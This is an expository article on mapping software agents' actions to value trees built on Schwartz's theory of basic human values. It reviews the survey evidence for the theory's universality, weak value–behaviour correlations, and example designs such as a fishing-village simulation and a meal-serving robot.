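# Automatically mapping actions to a value hierarchy using Schwartz's theory of basic human values

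## Schwartz's ten basic values and the problem of linking them to actions

Mapping actions to a value hierarchy lets designers build software agents that choose actions based on values as well as goals. A designer takes a few very general human values, breaks each into more specific ones, and links the agent's possible actions to the specific ones. Many designers take the general values from the theory of basic human values, which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out in 1992. Schwartz holds that people everywhere recognise the same ten values but rank them differently. So far designers have mostly linked actions to values by hand, a step that automatic mapping would give to a program.

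*Simulations with Values* (Heidari, Jensen and Dignum, 2018) describes a computer model of a fishing village in which the same action can serve different values, depending on its purpose. The villagers choose jobs, hold social events and decide, about once a week in simulated time, whether to donate to the village council, which funds the school, social care, care for the elderly and the local factory. A villager who donates to keep the village going serves tradition, one of Schwartz's ten basic values, because the model places "donate to council" under the concrete value "sustain village", and "sustain village" under tradition. If his neighbour gives the same sum because she wants people to be more equal, her donation falls under "equality", which belongs to universalism. A villager who keeps his money also serves a value, either power if he wants wealth or self-direction if he wants independence.

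A value tree links a basic value at its root, through more concrete values, to actions at its leaves. An action promotes a value when it advances that value's goal and demotes the value when it hinders that goal. Donating money for the sake of equality promotes universalism but may demote power, because the donor has less money afterwards. Whether the donor finds this worthwhile depends on her value priorities, the relative importance she gives each value. Designers often program characters like this donor as BDI agents, which have beliefs about their surroundings, desires (goals they could pursue) and intentions (plans they have chosen). Such agents can use values to choose between plans that reach the same goal.

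### What counts as a value

Schwartz's research grew out of an earlier survey by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who asked people to rank two lists of 18 values but had no theory of what kinds of value there are. Schwartz set out to supply one. He defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Schwartz, in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter he wrote for the European Social Survey, gives six features that all values share:

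1. Values are beliefs tied to feeling. People who prize independence become agitated when somebody threatens it and despair when they cannot protect it.
2. They refer to desirable goals, such as social equality or fairness.
3. They transcend specific actions and situations. Honesty may matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends, whereas a norm or an attitude usually concerns one kind of act or object.
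4. They serve as standards. People judge actions, policies and other people by whether these help or hinder what they cherish.
5. They stand in an order of importance, which makes up a person's or a culture's value priorities.
6. The relative importance of all the values at stake guides action. Going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation, and the trade-off among them guides the choice.

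About a decade earlier, *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) listed five features of values, omitting the one about trade-offs. Those five are enough to distinguish values such as security and independence from needs such as thirst and attitudes such as a preference for blue ties. But trade-offs matter a great deal to anyone programming an agent, because a designer who labels churchgoing only as "tradition" leaves out most of what the churchgoer is weighing.

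### The ten values and their derivation

These features define what a value is but not which values exist. Schwartz derives the values themselves from three requirements that every person and society must cope with: the needs of individuals as biological organisms, the conditions of coordinated social interaction, and the needs of groups to survive and function. People have to communicate about these requirements to meet them together, and they do so using values, which in Schwartz's account are the requirements expressed as conscious goals.

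Schwartz derives conformity from the requirements of interaction and group survival, because interaction runs smoothly and groups hold together only if individuals restrain impulses that might hurt others. He derives self-direction from an organism's need for mastery and from the autonomy and independence that interaction requires. Schwartz and Bilsky first used this reasoning in *Toward a Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values* (1987) and arrived at eight domains of value, including enjoyment and maturity. By 1992 Schwartz had ten. The table gives each value's defining goal, the requirements from which he derives it in the 1994 article, and some of the specific values he groups under it.

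| Basic value | Motivational goal | Derived from | Specific values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently: choosing, creating, exploring | Organism, interaction | Creativity, freedom |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Organism | Daring, a varied life |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Organism | Pleasure, enjoying life |
| Achievement | Personal success through competence, by society's standards | Interaction, group | Ambitious, capable |
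| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Interaction, group | Authority, wealth |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Organism, interaction, group | National security, social order |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts and impulses that might upset others or break social expectations | Interaction, group | Politeness, obedient |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Group | Humble, devout |
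| Benevolence | The welfare of people with whom one has frequent contact | Organism, interaction, group | Helpful, honest |
| Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Organism, group | Equality, protecting the environment |

Schwartz thinks that universalism emerges only when people meet outsiders, recognise that groups depend on one another and become aware that natural resources are scarce. He also considered an eleventh value, spirituality, whose goal is to find meaning in life. It has the formal features of a value, but he doubts that it follows from the three requirements of human existence, and so doubts that all cultures recognise it.

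Some of the ten values are similar, so anyone labelling actions has to know how they differ. In *Basic Human Values*, an overview of the theory, Schwartz distinguishes benevolence, which is concern for the in-group, from universalism, which is concern for everyone. Power and achievement both concern social esteem, but achievement involves gaining it by performing well in concrete interactions, and power by holding a dominant position in the wider social system. Conformity is submission to people whose expectations may change, as when someone obeys a boss, while tradition is submission to customs fixed in the past, as when someone keeps a religious fast.

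### The value circle

The theory also describes how acting on one value can help or hinder the pursuit of others. Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle in this order: universalism, benevolence, conformity and tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Adjacent values share a motive, and the farther apart two values are, the more their motives conflict.

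Achievement and power are compatible because success tends to bring social position and authority, which make further success easier. Achievement and benevolence conflict because a person seeking his own success is likely to get in the way of efforts to help people who need him. This conflict applies to single acts. Schwartz notes in a later restatement of the theory that people can and do pursue competing values, but through different acts, at different times and in different settings. For example, a villager may donate to the council one week and start trying to become mayor the next.

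Two dimensions summarise the circle, and their four ends are the higher-order groups:

- Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) stands against conservation (security, conformity and tradition). People at one end prize independent thought and new experience; people at the other prize order, self-restraint and the preservation of what exists.
- Self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) stands against self-enhancement (power and achievement), so that concern for others' welfare opposes the pursuit of one's own success and dominance.

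Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. Tradition and conformity share one wedge of the circle because both put society's expectations ahead of the self. Schwartz places tradition on the outer side because it conflicts more strongly with the opposing values. The fishing-village model uses only four of the ten values, one from each group: universalism, power, tradition and self-direction. The decision whether to donate therefore involves both dimensions, since each of the two values that favour giving is opposite one that favours keeping the money.

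The boundaries between the ten values are less firm than they look in a table. Schwartz treats the circle as a continuum of motives, like a colour wheel, and wrote in 1992 that his way of dividing it was arbitrary and might be replaced by a better one. There may therefore be no right answer about whether an act belongs to adjacent values such as conformity or tradition, though there should be one for distant values such as tradition and stimulation. Calculating with positions on the circle is also risky, because neighbouring values may be unequally spaced and values drawn opposite each other are not necessarily the pair in sharpest conflict.

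### From ten values to nineteen

Twenty years after the first version, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the same circle more finely in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* because they had found that some of the ten values combined goals that behave differently. Their clearest example is security, which covers both a person's own safety and the stability of society. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences but concern for personal safety did not, a difference that a single security score would have hidden.

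The team looked for separable parts in the definition of each value, then checked each candidate against earlier survey data and dropped some. The definition of stimulation mentions excitement, novelty and challenge, but survey answers on the three clustered together, so the team kept stimulation as a single value. Humility came from the survey data instead. The definition of tradition does not mention it, but several of the survey questions on tradition turned out to measure it.

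| 1992 value | 2012 values and their goals |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thought: freedom to develop one's own ideas and abilities. Action: freedom to decide what one does |
| Stimulation | Stimulation: excitement, novelty and change |
| Hedonism | Hedonism: pleasure |
| Achievement | Achievement: success by social standards |
| Power | Dominance: control over people. Resources: control of material and social resources |
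| (between power and security) | Face: keeping up one's public image and avoiding humiliation |
| Security | Personal: safety in one's immediate surroundings. Societal: safety and stability in the wider society |
| Tradition | Tradition: preserving cultural, family or religious traditions |
| Conformity | Rules: compliance with laws, rules and formal obligations. Interpersonal: not upsetting or harming other people |
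| (between conservation and self-transcendence) | Humility: recognising how little one matters in the larger scheme of things |
| Benevolence | Dependability: being a reliable member of the in-group. Caring: devotion to the welfare of its members |
| Universalism | Concern: equality, justice and protection for all people. Nature: preserving the natural environment. Tolerance: accepting and understanding those who differ from oneself |

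Since the nineteen values span the same range as the ten, a researcher can merge neighbouring values to get back to the ten, or merge further to get the four groups. How well surveys support either list is a separate question. The finer list makes it slightly easier to map actions to values. For example, a gift made to promote equality falls under universalism–concern, and throwing back undersized fish to preserve the stock falls under universalism–nature.

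### Why the values do not pick out actions

All nineteen values are still goals rather than actions. Because values transcend situations, the theory can apply in any country or trade, but for the same reason it doesn't list actions for a designer to use. Schwartz does offer a rule for linking specific values to basic ones. A specific value such as "wealth" represents a basic value such as power when actions that express or attain the specific value promote the goal of the basic one. A value tree has the same structure, with actions at the bottom, specific values in the middle and basic values at the top. The designer still has to work out which actions express which specific value in this village.

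The donation tree shows how much is left to the modeller's judgement. "Equality", "wealth" and "independent" are all items on Schwartz's survey list, and he had already assigned each to a basic value. The modellers added "sustain village" themselves and put it under tradition. They could have argued for benevolence, since the council spends the money on a school and on elderly people whom the donor presumably knows, but benevolence was not among the four values in their model. Heidari and colleagues know of no standard way to turn Schwartz's values into concrete ones, and they write that researchers have done it "according to their taste".

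The labelling is also hard because one action can serve many values. A villager may go fishing to feel close to nature (universalism), for the adventure (stimulation), for money (power) or because his family always has (tradition and conformity). People who share a value can also act differently because their beliefs differ. Heidari and colleagues imagine two people who both want to protect the environment. One buys an electric car because it emits less in use. The other thinks the chemicals in the battery make electric cars worse than petrol ones, and takes the bus.

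*Value Priorities and Behavior* (Schwartz, 1996) shows what careful labelling by hand involves. In its experiment, ninety students each divided money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group. They could take 2.5 shekels and give 2 (the cooperative choice), take 2.5 and give nothing, or take 3 and give 1. To predict who would cooperate, Schwartz considered what each option meant for the goals of each of the ten values. Power should count most against cooperation, because it justifies gain at other people's expense. Achievement should count against it less, because taking an extra half-shekel wins little admiration, and so should hedonism, which conflicts with the small self-sacrifice that cooperating requires. He expected benevolence to favour cooperation more than universalism would, because sharing in a laboratory game is more a matter of ordinary decency than of social justice.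 He expected conformity to favour it too, because cooperating was conventional, and judged the other four values more or less irrelevant.

The results largely supported Schwartz's predictions. Cooperation correlated with the importance students gave to benevolence (0.38) and to power (−0.37). So hand labelling can be done well. But Schwartz, who created the theory, was labelling one decision with three options in a setting he had helped to simplify, and he based his reasoning partly on that setting. He might have put universalism first if the students had been dividing a relief fund among strangers. He also warns that single acts are hard to predict from values because so much in the situation also affects them.

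Formal work on value-driven agents mostly starts after this step. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) has agents act to bring about a state of the world that fits their values better than the current one. It provides a framework for attaching values to descriptions of the world, but keeps the relation between the two abstract. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (2019) formalises what it means for values to conform or conflict when an agent executes an action, and mentions plan selection for BDI agents as one use of values in computing. *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019) gives every action a set of values that matter for it (functionality but perhaps not beauty, when somebody buys furniture), and explicitly leaves open how a modeller forms the set. These are reasonable starting points for theory, but someone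 still has to decide which values matter for each action.

Automating the step would save labour. The fishing village has fifteen actions (nine occupations, two choices about donating and four about events), so checking each against four values takes sixty judgements, and checking each against all nineteen would take 285. One person could do that by hand, but nobody could do it for an assistant that receives thousands of different requests, and no designer can label in advance an action that the agent first encounters while it is running. Automation may help even more by making labels consistent. If two research groups label the same donation differently, their simulated villages may behave differently because of the labels rather than the values. A shared procedure would let the groups compare results and reuse each other's trees.

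Heidari and colleagues think that values play an explicit part mainly in large decisions, such as moving house or changing jobs, and that goals and norms govern most of daily life, so a program would not need to label every action. Where values do matter, however, a description of the outward act will often be too little to identify them. "Donated to the council" could reflect tradition or universalism, and "bought an electric car" could describe a buyer who cares about emissions or one who wants to impress the neighbours. The program also needs the person's purpose, and sometimes the beliefs behind it.

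## How well the evidence supports a universal structure of values

People who call Schwartz's values universal may mean four different things: that people everywhere recognise the same ten values, that the values fall in the same circular order everywhere, that societies largely agree on which values matter most, or that a person's value priorities predict their behaviour. A designer who puts the ten values at the top of a value tree relies mostly on the claims about recognition and order, which have good though imperfect support. A designer who wants a program to infer people's values from their actions also relies on the claim about behaviour, which has much weaker support.

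### The two questionnaires

Nearly all the evidence on the structure of values comes from questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents read a list of 56 or 57 specific values, each with a short explanation, such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)". They rate each one as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). They first pick the values most and least important to them, as reference points for rating the rest. A person's score for a basic value is the average of their ratings of the specific values under it.

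Rokeach asked people to rank values, but Schwartz gives several reasons for having them rate values instead. Ranking forces people to choose between values they may consider equally important, whereas in most everyday decisions they are only vaguely aware of such conflicts. Rating also lets them reject a value, which matters because people in one culture may want to avoid what people in another admire.

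The survey suits people who are used to thinking about abstract words out of context. For children from the age of 11, elderly people and adults without Western-style schooling, Schwartz and his collaborators developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes 40 people in a sentence or two each. One portrait describes a man who wants a lot of money and expensive things. Respondents indicate how much each person is like them, and researchers infer their values from the answers without mentioning values. Schwartz explains that a second questionnaire also let researchers check whether support for the theory depended on the first one. The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 portraits in many European countries.

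People use rating scales differently, and Julie Anne Lee points out that many respondents rate most values as important. Researchers therefore usually centre the scores by subtracting each person's average rating from their rating of each value. Suppose one villager rates every value 6, including tradition, while her neighbour rates tradition 5 and averages 3 overall. Her raw score for tradition is higher, but after centring she scores 0 and he scores 2, because tradition matters more to him relative to his other values.

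Centring makes a person's scores add up to roughly zero, so if some go up, others must come down. With ten equally variable scores, the correlations between them will average −0.11 even if no two values conflict. A small negative correlation between two centred scores is therefore poor evidence of conflict.

### From correlations to a map

Researchers test the circle by measuring how strongly people's ratings of different values correlate. If people who prize an exciting life also tend to prize a varied life, the two values probably share a motive. Multidimensional scaling turns a table of these correlations into a map. It represents each value as a point and moves the points until the distances fit the correlations as well as possible, with highly correlated values close together and negatively correlated ones far apart. The version Schwartz used, Smallest Space Analysis, uses only the rank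 order of the correlations, so lowering all of them equally would not change the map.

A small example with invented correlations shows why the map needs two dimensions. Suppose "equality" and "wealth" correlate at −0.4, "obedient" and "a varied life" at −0.5, and the other four pairs at 0. Values with lower correlations should be farther apart, but these four can't be arranged that way on a line. Obedient and a varied life would both have to lie between equality and wealth, because each must be nearer to those two than they are to each other. That would put obedient and a varied life closer together than equality and wealth, when they should be farther apart. In two dimensions, the four values fit as a slightly stretched square, with equality opposite wealth and obedient opposite a varied life. A fifth value that correlated positively with both equality and obedient, as "helpful" might,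 would land between those two corners, which is where the theory puts benevolence.

In the real analyses, the map has 56 points, and the researcher tries to divide it into one wedge per basic value. Schwartz generally counted a region as confirming a basic value if he had linked at least 70 per cent of the specific values in it to that basic value beforehand. Bilsky and Janik, in *The Structural Organization of Human Values*, favour scaling because its picture makes it easy to see how distinct the values are. However, the data fix only the points, so the researcher has some freedom in drawing the lines between them. For four of his samples, Schwartz used a different view of a three-dimensional map. To guard against seeing only what he expected, he had at least two judges search each map for meaningful regions that the theory had not predicted.

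### Whether people recognise the same ten values

In *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992), Schwartz analyzed data from 20 countries and concluded that the basic values, and most of the specific ones, mean much the same in most groups. When he averaged 36 samples into a single map, all ten values appeared in separate regions. Averaging hides differences between samples, so mapping each sample separately is a better test. By 1994 Schwartz had done this for 97 samples from 44 countries, with 25,863 respondents.

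All ten values had regions of their own in only 29 per cent of the samples. The commonest result, in 39 per cent, was eight separate regions and two values that ran together. Values that ran together were usually neighbours on the circle, and in 84 per cent of samples every value had either its own region or one that it shared with a neighbour. Some values were easier to tell apart than others:

| Basic value | Samples with a region of its own | Samples with its own region or one shared with neighbours |
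|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 94% | 96% |
| Power | 92% | 94% |
| Tradition | 89% | 99% |
| Hedonism | 79% | 94% |
| Self-direction | 75% | 100% |
| Universalism | 74% | 100% |
| Security | 74% | 99% |
| Stimulation | 70% | 99% |
| Benevolence | 63% | 100% |
| Conformity | 60% | 100% |

Schwartz thinks the right-hand column is more accurate, because he and Lilach Sagiv attributed most of the mixing between neighbouring values to random variation.

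Schwartz also checked whether his list of values was complete. In 19 samples, local researchers added values they thought the survey had missed. Nearly all of them appeared where the theory predicted, such as chastity under tradition and cleverness under achievement. The exception was in Poland, where four values related to good citizenship formed their own region among teachers, though not among students. Spirituality, the possible eleventh value, formed a region in only 42 per cent of samples, even after Schwartz relaxed the criterion for it. That result makes the evidence for the other ten more convincing, since it shows that a candidate value could fail the test.

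Specific values are less consistent across samples than basic ones. In *Identifying Culture-Specifics in the Content and Structure of Values*, Schwartz and Sagiv (1995) analysed 88 samples from 40 countries and found 44 specific values with highly consistent meanings, but in the average sample about 16 per cent of specific values fell outside the region of their basic value. This affects a value tree because its middle layer consists of specific values. A designer can confidently place "wealth" under power, where it appeared in 95 per cent of the 97 samples in the 1994 article, but "self-respect" appeared under achievement, its most common region, in only 36 per cent.

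The samples also leave out many people. Schoolteachers and university students made up 83 of the 97 samples, and Schwartz acknowledges that he tested only contemporary literate cultures. He later reported evidence for the structure from 67 nations, but adding countries does little to show whether people in small-scale societies without writing recognise the same values. Respondents' answers also show only that they distinguish the ten values when given examples of each, which is a weaker result than their coming up with the same ten unprompted.

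### Whether the order is the same everywhere

The evidence strongly supports the two broad oppositions in the circle. Openness to change was opposite conservation in 96 of the 97 samples, and self-transcendence was opposite self-enhancement in 94.

The order of all ten values is less regular. Schwartz measured each sample's departure from the theory by counting how many swaps of neighbouring values, or "moves", would restore the predicted order. Hedonism on the wrong side of stimulation, for example, counts as one move. Ten samples matched the circle exactly, the median was 1.7 moves, and 88 per cent of samples needed fewer than five. All but one needed fewer than seven, which Schwartz considers significantly better than chance. This standard is lenient, because a sample that needs six moves still passes. Students in Brazil matched the theory exactly, while students in India needed 6.5 moves,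 and two samples of Chinese teachers needed 1.5 and 6. The fit was somewhat better in Europe and other Western countries than in the Far East and South America. Schwartz concludes that the precise order is not universal but is a reasonable approximation for the vast majority of samples.

The perfect match in the averaged 1992 map is also weaker evidence because Schwartz revised the theory to fit that map. The map put tradition on the outer side of conformity, which contradicted an earlier version of the theory. Samples collected afterwards give a fairer test.

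Later researchers used stricter methods, such as confirmatory factor analysis, in which they state in advance which questions measure which value and then check whether this model reproduces the correlations in the data. Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, report that many scaling studies had confirmed the theory before these tests raised doubts about the questions. Researchers have had particular trouble with the European Social Survey's short version of the questionnaire. It has only about two questions for each value, which makes it hard to distinguish all ten values, although the broad dimensions can still be distinguished.

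Researchers who compare countries also need measurement invariance, which means that the same questions measure the same value in each country and are as closely tied to it in one country as in another. Comparing averages has a stricter requirement, that people who care equally about a value give the same answers wherever they live. If Norwegians find it embarrassing to admit that they want to be rich and Greeks do not, Greeks will appear to value power more even if both value it equally. *Bringing Values Back In* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) examined whether the European Social Survey's 21 questions are adequate for comparing values across 20 countries. A scaling map for each country cannot answer that question, because two countries can have the same pattern of correlations and still use the answer scale differently.

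The most troubling result for the circle comes from a meta-analysis of 318 studies. The researchers grouped the tables of correlations by similarity into eight clusters, and only three fitted the theory well. Two clearly did not, including one made up of Eastern European samples from the European Social Survey. Differences between the questionnaires may explain part of this. Wealth may also matter. Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations among Higher Order Values around the World*, found that one opposition among the broad groups of values holds in most countries, while another is pronounced only in richer ones.

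The 2012 refinement did better on its first test. Schwartz's team gave a new questionnaire to 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries, and both factor analysis and scaling supported the distinction between the nineteen values. The values mostly followed the predicted order. Follow-up studies then linked the nineteen values to everyday behaviours. According to *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, these studies found that behaviours expressing the values also form a circle.

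The same data can support both ten values and nineteen because, Schwartz argues, the borders on his continuum of motives are "conceptually convenient decisions about where one fuzzy set ends and another begins". On this view, neighbouring values should mix in some samples, and only mixing between distant values would count against the theory. This is a fair description of the maps, but if the borders are conventional, the evidence cannot show that there are exactly ten basic values. The claim that people everywhere recognise "the same ten" then means that they recognise the same range of motives in roughly the same order. Designers who test a labelling program could therefore penalise it less for confusing neighbouring values than for confusing distant ones.

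### Which values matter most

Societies also agree surprisingly closely on which values are important. *The Perception of Family, City, and Country Values Is Often Biased* (Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues, 2018) summarises a comparison of more than 56 countries by Schwartz and Anat Bardi. On average, benevolence came first, followed by self-direction and universalism. Power, tradition and stimulation came last. Schwartz and Bardi attribute the high rank of benevolence to its usefulness, since people who care about those around them will cooperate without supervision.

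The agreement is between countries' average priorities, and individuals within a country differ a good deal. According to *Value Instantiations* (Hanel, Vione and colleagues, 2017), differences between nations account for only 2 to 12 per cent of the variation in people's values. Giving every simulated villager the average priorities of their country would therefore remove most of the variety that the theory describes. Respondents may also rate benevolence highly partly because it sounds good, and centring does not correct for this because it shifts all of a person's ratings by the same amount.

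People can also agree on how important a value is but disagree about what it requires. Using European Social Survey data from more than 56,700 people in 31 countries, Hanel, Vione and colleagues found that Turks endorsed equal treatment and equal opportunities about as strongly as everyone else, averaging 2.06 against 2.10 on a six-point scale where 1 is the strongest endorsement. But Turks agreed much more strongly that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, averaging 2.20 against 3.61 on a five-point scale where 1 means strong agreement. In Turkey, people who endorsed equality more strongly were slightly more likely to favour men.

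### Whether values predict behaviour

In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) ran three studies to test whether the full range of values relates to common, recurrent behaviours. Participants suggested behaviours that express each value, and values should predict these better than behaviours chosen from theory alone. Stimulation and tradition related strongly to the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction related moderately, while security, conformity, achievement and benevolence related only marginally.

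Bardi and Schwartz suspect that social norms explain much of the difference. Nearly everybody helps a friend move house because friends expect it, so people who value benevolence don't stand out. Few people feel pressure to go parachuting, so those who go are more likely to want excitement. If this is right, a program will have the most trouble inferring values from the decent, ordinary behaviour that makes up most of social life.

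Schwartz gives correlations for three behaviours: how ninety Israeli students played the money-sharing game, which coalition adults in the Rome area said they had voted for in 2001, and what political activism French respondents to the European Social Survey reported.

| Basic value | Cooperating in the game (Israel, 90 people) | Voting centre-right (Italy, 2,849) | Political activism (France, 1,244) |
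|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 0.32 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Benevolence | 0.38 | −0.18 | 0.10 |
| Conformity | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.19 |
| Tradition | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.16 |
| Security | −0.08 | 0.20 | −0.31 |
| Power | −0.37 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Achievement | −0.19 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Hedonism | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Stimulation | −0.08 | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| Self-direction | 0.06 | −0.08 | 0.17 |

The correlations rise and fall around the circle much as the theory predicts. They also compare well with those for demographic factors in the Italian election, where income, occupation, education, gender, marital status and age each correlated with the vote at less than 0.08. Still, none of the value correlations reaches 0.4, and several are close to zero.

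Considering values in combination helps predict behaviour. Schwartz divided the students in the game into four groups by whether they were above or below the median on benevolence and on power. Of those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87 per cent cooperated, compared with between 35 and 43 per cent in each of the other groups. Valuing benevolence went with more cooperation only when the student also rated power low. An agent that considers only the value an action promotes, and ignores the one it demotes, would miss this.

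There are too few comparable studies of values and behaviour for meta-analyses to give a firmer figure. Fischer (2017), in *From Values to Behavior and from Behavior to Values*, concludes from a literature review that people's reports of their behaviour correlate moderately with the matching values, especially when people face few constraints. When Fischer and Diana Boer tried to pool studies of values, attitudes and behaviour, so few examined the same behaviour repeatedly that they could analyse only attitudes. A meta-analysis of a narrower subject, Saroglou, Delpierre and Dernelle's *Values and Religiosity* (2004), pooled 21 samples from 15 countries and found that religious people tend to favour conservation values. But religiosity is a lasting pattern of belief and practice, so its link with values does not show that values predict single acts.

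Using questionnaires to measure both values and behaviour can also inflate the correlation between them, Fischer warns. For example, somebody who has just described herself as caring about nature may remember recycling more often than she did. Reports from friends only partly solve this problem, because friends tend to share values and see each other favourably. Stated intentions are also a poor substitute for observed behaviour. Fischer cites a meta-analysis of 47 experimental tests in which intentions correlated with behaviour at only 0.18, and another on physical activity in which the correlation was 0.07.

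A correlation also does not show that the value came first. People may take up a behaviour because of their job or their friends and come to value it later, and Fischer thinks the research on speeches and rituals points in this direction. There is some experimental evidence that values influence action. In one experiment that Hanel, Vione and colleagues describe, researchers gave people in Britain either environmental or financial reasons for sharing cars. Those who read the environmental reasons were afterwards more likely to recycle, but no more likely to choose scrap paper over new paper, though that also helps the environment. Hanel, Vione and colleagues think this is because British people see recycling as a typical way of protecting the environment and rarely think of using scrap paper.

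The actions typical of a value vary from place to place. The same team asked about 60 people in João Pessoa, a Brazilian city with a very high murder rate, and 60 in Cardiff to describe situations in which particular values matter. For family security, ten Brazilians and two Britons mentioned protecting the home against intruders. For protecting the environment, fourteen Britons and two Brazilians mentioned changing how they travel, while eleven Brazilians and three Britons mentioned saving water. The samples were small and mostly students, but the results suggest that a list of actions drawn up in one country may work badly in another. Other researchers who reused Bardi and Schwartz's behaviours in Canada got somewhat lower correlations, possibly for this reason.

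Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are Value–Behavior Relations Stronger Than Previously Thought?*, accept that correlations between values and behavior are usually weak to moderate, but propose that they are stronger among people to whom the value matters more. This is plausible, since someone devoted to tradition may keep every fast, while two people who care little about tradition may differ in whether they fast for unrelated reasons. This pattern would help a program that already had data on a person's priorities, but not one that had to infer them.

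### Inferring a value from a single action

A correlation of 0.3 can be useful for comparing large groups but nearly useless for judging one person. If half of a population does something, such as donating to the council, and this correlates at 0.3 with the importance people give to universalism, about 62 per cent of the donors will be above the median on universalism, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. With no correlation, 50 per cent would be. The figure is 58 per cent for a correlation of 0.2 and 66 per cent for 0.38, the highest in the table above. A program that assumed each donor was above the median on universalism would therefore be wrong about a third of the time or more.

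Even with the striking result from the money-sharing game, it is hard to infer a student's values from whether they cooperated. Students who rated benevolence high and power low cooperated at more than twice the rate of any other group, but if Schwartz's four groups had been equally large, they would have made up only 40 to 45 per cent of those who cooperated.

Designers can still attach actions to values, because the correlations are about which people do an act, while a value tree is about which goal the act serves. Donating for the sake of equality promotes universalism even if many donors care little for equality and give because their neighbours do. But the correlations do rule out inferring a donor's priorities from one donation. A program has a better chance of inferring them if it observes many acts in different settings, particularly acts that norms do not require, or if it can find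 out why the person acted.

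## Building a tree from abstract values down to actions

Schwartz arranged his values in a circle, while computer scientists and philosophers of technology developed the trees that connect values to actions. They were solving different problems, so their trees differ in what the bottom level contains and in what a link between two levels means.

### Two kinds of link

Two people may both want a house that is fun and comfortable and still disagree about which house to buy. Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues wanted a computer to argue about such disagreements. *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions* treats a value as a perspective, which is a way of ordering outcomes from worse to better. Formally, a perspective is a preorder, which means that every outcome ranks at least as high as itself, and if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high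 as C. A perspective doesn't have to rank every pair of outcomes, which suits a value like fun, because some houses are fun in ways that are hard to compare.

To make an abstract perspective concrete, the modeller lists the narrower perspectives that influence it, and repeats this until each one depends on a single attribute. In van der Weide and colleagues' example of two house buyers, one breaks fun down into how central the house is, which depends on the neighbourhood. He breaks comfort down into quietness and size, and size depends on floor area. The other buyer thinks fun means living close to nature. She counts parking space as part of comfort because she owns a car, and she leaves costs out of her tree because she has just won the lottery.

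Influence can also be negative. A $200,000 house ranks higher on costs than a $150,000 one, and costs negatively influence the first buyer's preferences, so the program infers that he prefers the cheaper house. The conclusion is provisional, because influence means only that outcomes better from one perspective tend to be better from another. One attribute can also count for an option from one perspective and against it from another. Downtown, for example, ranks highest of the three neighbourhoods for sociability and lowest for quiet.

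This tree has the buyer's overall preferences at the top and includes none of Schwartz's values. Heidari and colleagues later built on van der Weide's model and put Schwartz's values at the top. They also noticed that van der Weide's model left out which values are compatible and which conflict.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a different kind of link in 2013. His value hierarchy connects values to norms, and norms to design requirements or goals. Each lower item exists for the sake of the one above it. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues adopted this hierarchy for a software agent in *No Pizza for You*.

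When the items at the bottom of the tree are actions, it matters whether a link means "influences" or "is done for the sake of". Influence includes side effects, while "for the sake of" covers only the purpose. A large house, for example, tends to be comfortable whether or not the buyer wanted comfort. If a villager donates to the council for the sake of equality, a tree of purposes puts her donation under equality and omits what it costs her. A tree of influences would include both effects but would not show which one she intended.

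### The meal robot and the fishing village

Cranefield and colleagues imagine a robot that orders and serves meals to an elderly person. Its tree has four levels:

- At the top is the robot's main value, supporting the user.
- Below it are three abstract values of the user: self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. These are three of Schwartz's four higher-order groups.
- Next come four concrete values: following the user's decision, and the user's health, wealth and sustainability.
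- At the bottom are four goals: a desired meal, a healthy meal, a cheap meal and a sustainable meal.

The tree ends in goals, so Cranefield and colleagues attach the actions separately. They label an action or plan with the number of points it adds to or subtracts from a concrete value. Choosing pizza from a multinational chain adds 20 to the value of following the user's desires. Eating the frozen meal adds 10 to health, and eating toast subtracts 10, although toast is also the cheap and sustainable choice. With numbers, one action can promote some values and demote others by different amounts, which a plain line in a tree can't show, but somebody has to choose the numbers.

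Heidari and colleagues instead draw a separate tree for each basic value and put actions at the bottom. Besides the donation trees, they have trees for jobs and social events. Villagers can organise or attend free events, which cost the organiser money, and commercial events, which earn the organiser money. The event trees connect these four actions to basic values through concrete values such as "equality", "social power" and "choosing own goals".

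| Action | Basic values it can serve |
|---|---|
| Organise a free event | Self-direction, universalism |
| Organise a commercial event | Self-direction, power |
| Attend a free event | Tradition, power |
| Attend a commercial event | Tradition, power |

Every action in the table appears in more than one tree, and so do many of the jobs. Being mayor can serve tradition, power or self-direction, while factory work and unemployment serve only tradition. Heidari and colleagues presumably put unemployment there because an unemployed villager still belongs to the community, but a modeller who saw it as freedom from a boss would have chosen self-direction.

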